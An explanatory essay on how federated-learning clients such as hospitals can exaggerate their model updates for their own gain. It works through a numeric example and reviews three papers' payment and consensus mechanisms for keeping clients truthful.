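Suppose three equally large hospitals have average stays of 10, 10 and 16 days and are training a model that predicts a single number. With honest updates, the model settles at 12. If the third hospital doubles all its updates, the model settles at 13. The third hospital's squared error falls from 16 to 9, while the other two hospitals' errors rise from 4 to 9. If those two could achieve an error of 6 by training alone, they would have gained from joining, but the lie leaves them worse off than if they had stayed out. They could exaggerate their updates too, but if all the hospitals keep exaggerating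 more, the steps eventually become so large that training breaks down.

In *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2024), Chakarov and colleagues discourage clients from exaggerating their updates by charging them according to the squared size of each update. The payments go to the other clients, so the budget balances. The paper proves that this removes the incentive to falsify updates when clients compute one gradient per round, and it bounds how much a client may have to pay.

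The payments make individual rationality harder to guarantee, because honest clients with unusual data also send large updates. When the model in the example predicts 12, the honest updates have sizes of 2, 2 and 4. If each client pays 0.1 times the square of its update and the others share the money equally, the third hospital pays a net 1.2 in that round and the other two receive a net 0.6 each. Doubling its update would raise the third hospital's net payment to 6, which is a strong deterrent. But even when it is honest, it pays the other two hospitals, although the model serves it worst. Before joining, it would have to compare the limit on its payments with the accuracy it expects to gain.

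Another approach, which economists call peer prediction, is to pay clients according to how their reports agree with other clients' reports. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) applies it to clients' reports of whether each parameter should go up or down. The method assumes that clients care only about their expected payment minus the cost of their effort, and that each parameter has one correct direction. An honest hospital whose data favors a different model could therefore look like one that is lying or not trying.

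Patel and Murhekar, in *Performative Personalization Incentivizes Truthfulness in Federated Learning*, use a "leave-one-out consensus mechanism", which presumably compares the models obtained by leaving out each client in turn. They show that the mechanism prevents any single client from harming the others by misreporting and identifies the client that tried. Checking every client multiplies the computation by the number of clients, so they also propose a version that runs only once.

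Their result requires that one model can suit every client, and that any one client can be left out and the others' data will still be enough to identify that model. A hospital whose patients need a different model violates the first condition. The second fails if only one hospital has data on a rare disease that the model has to cover, which is also when its partners would most need to know that its updates are honest.
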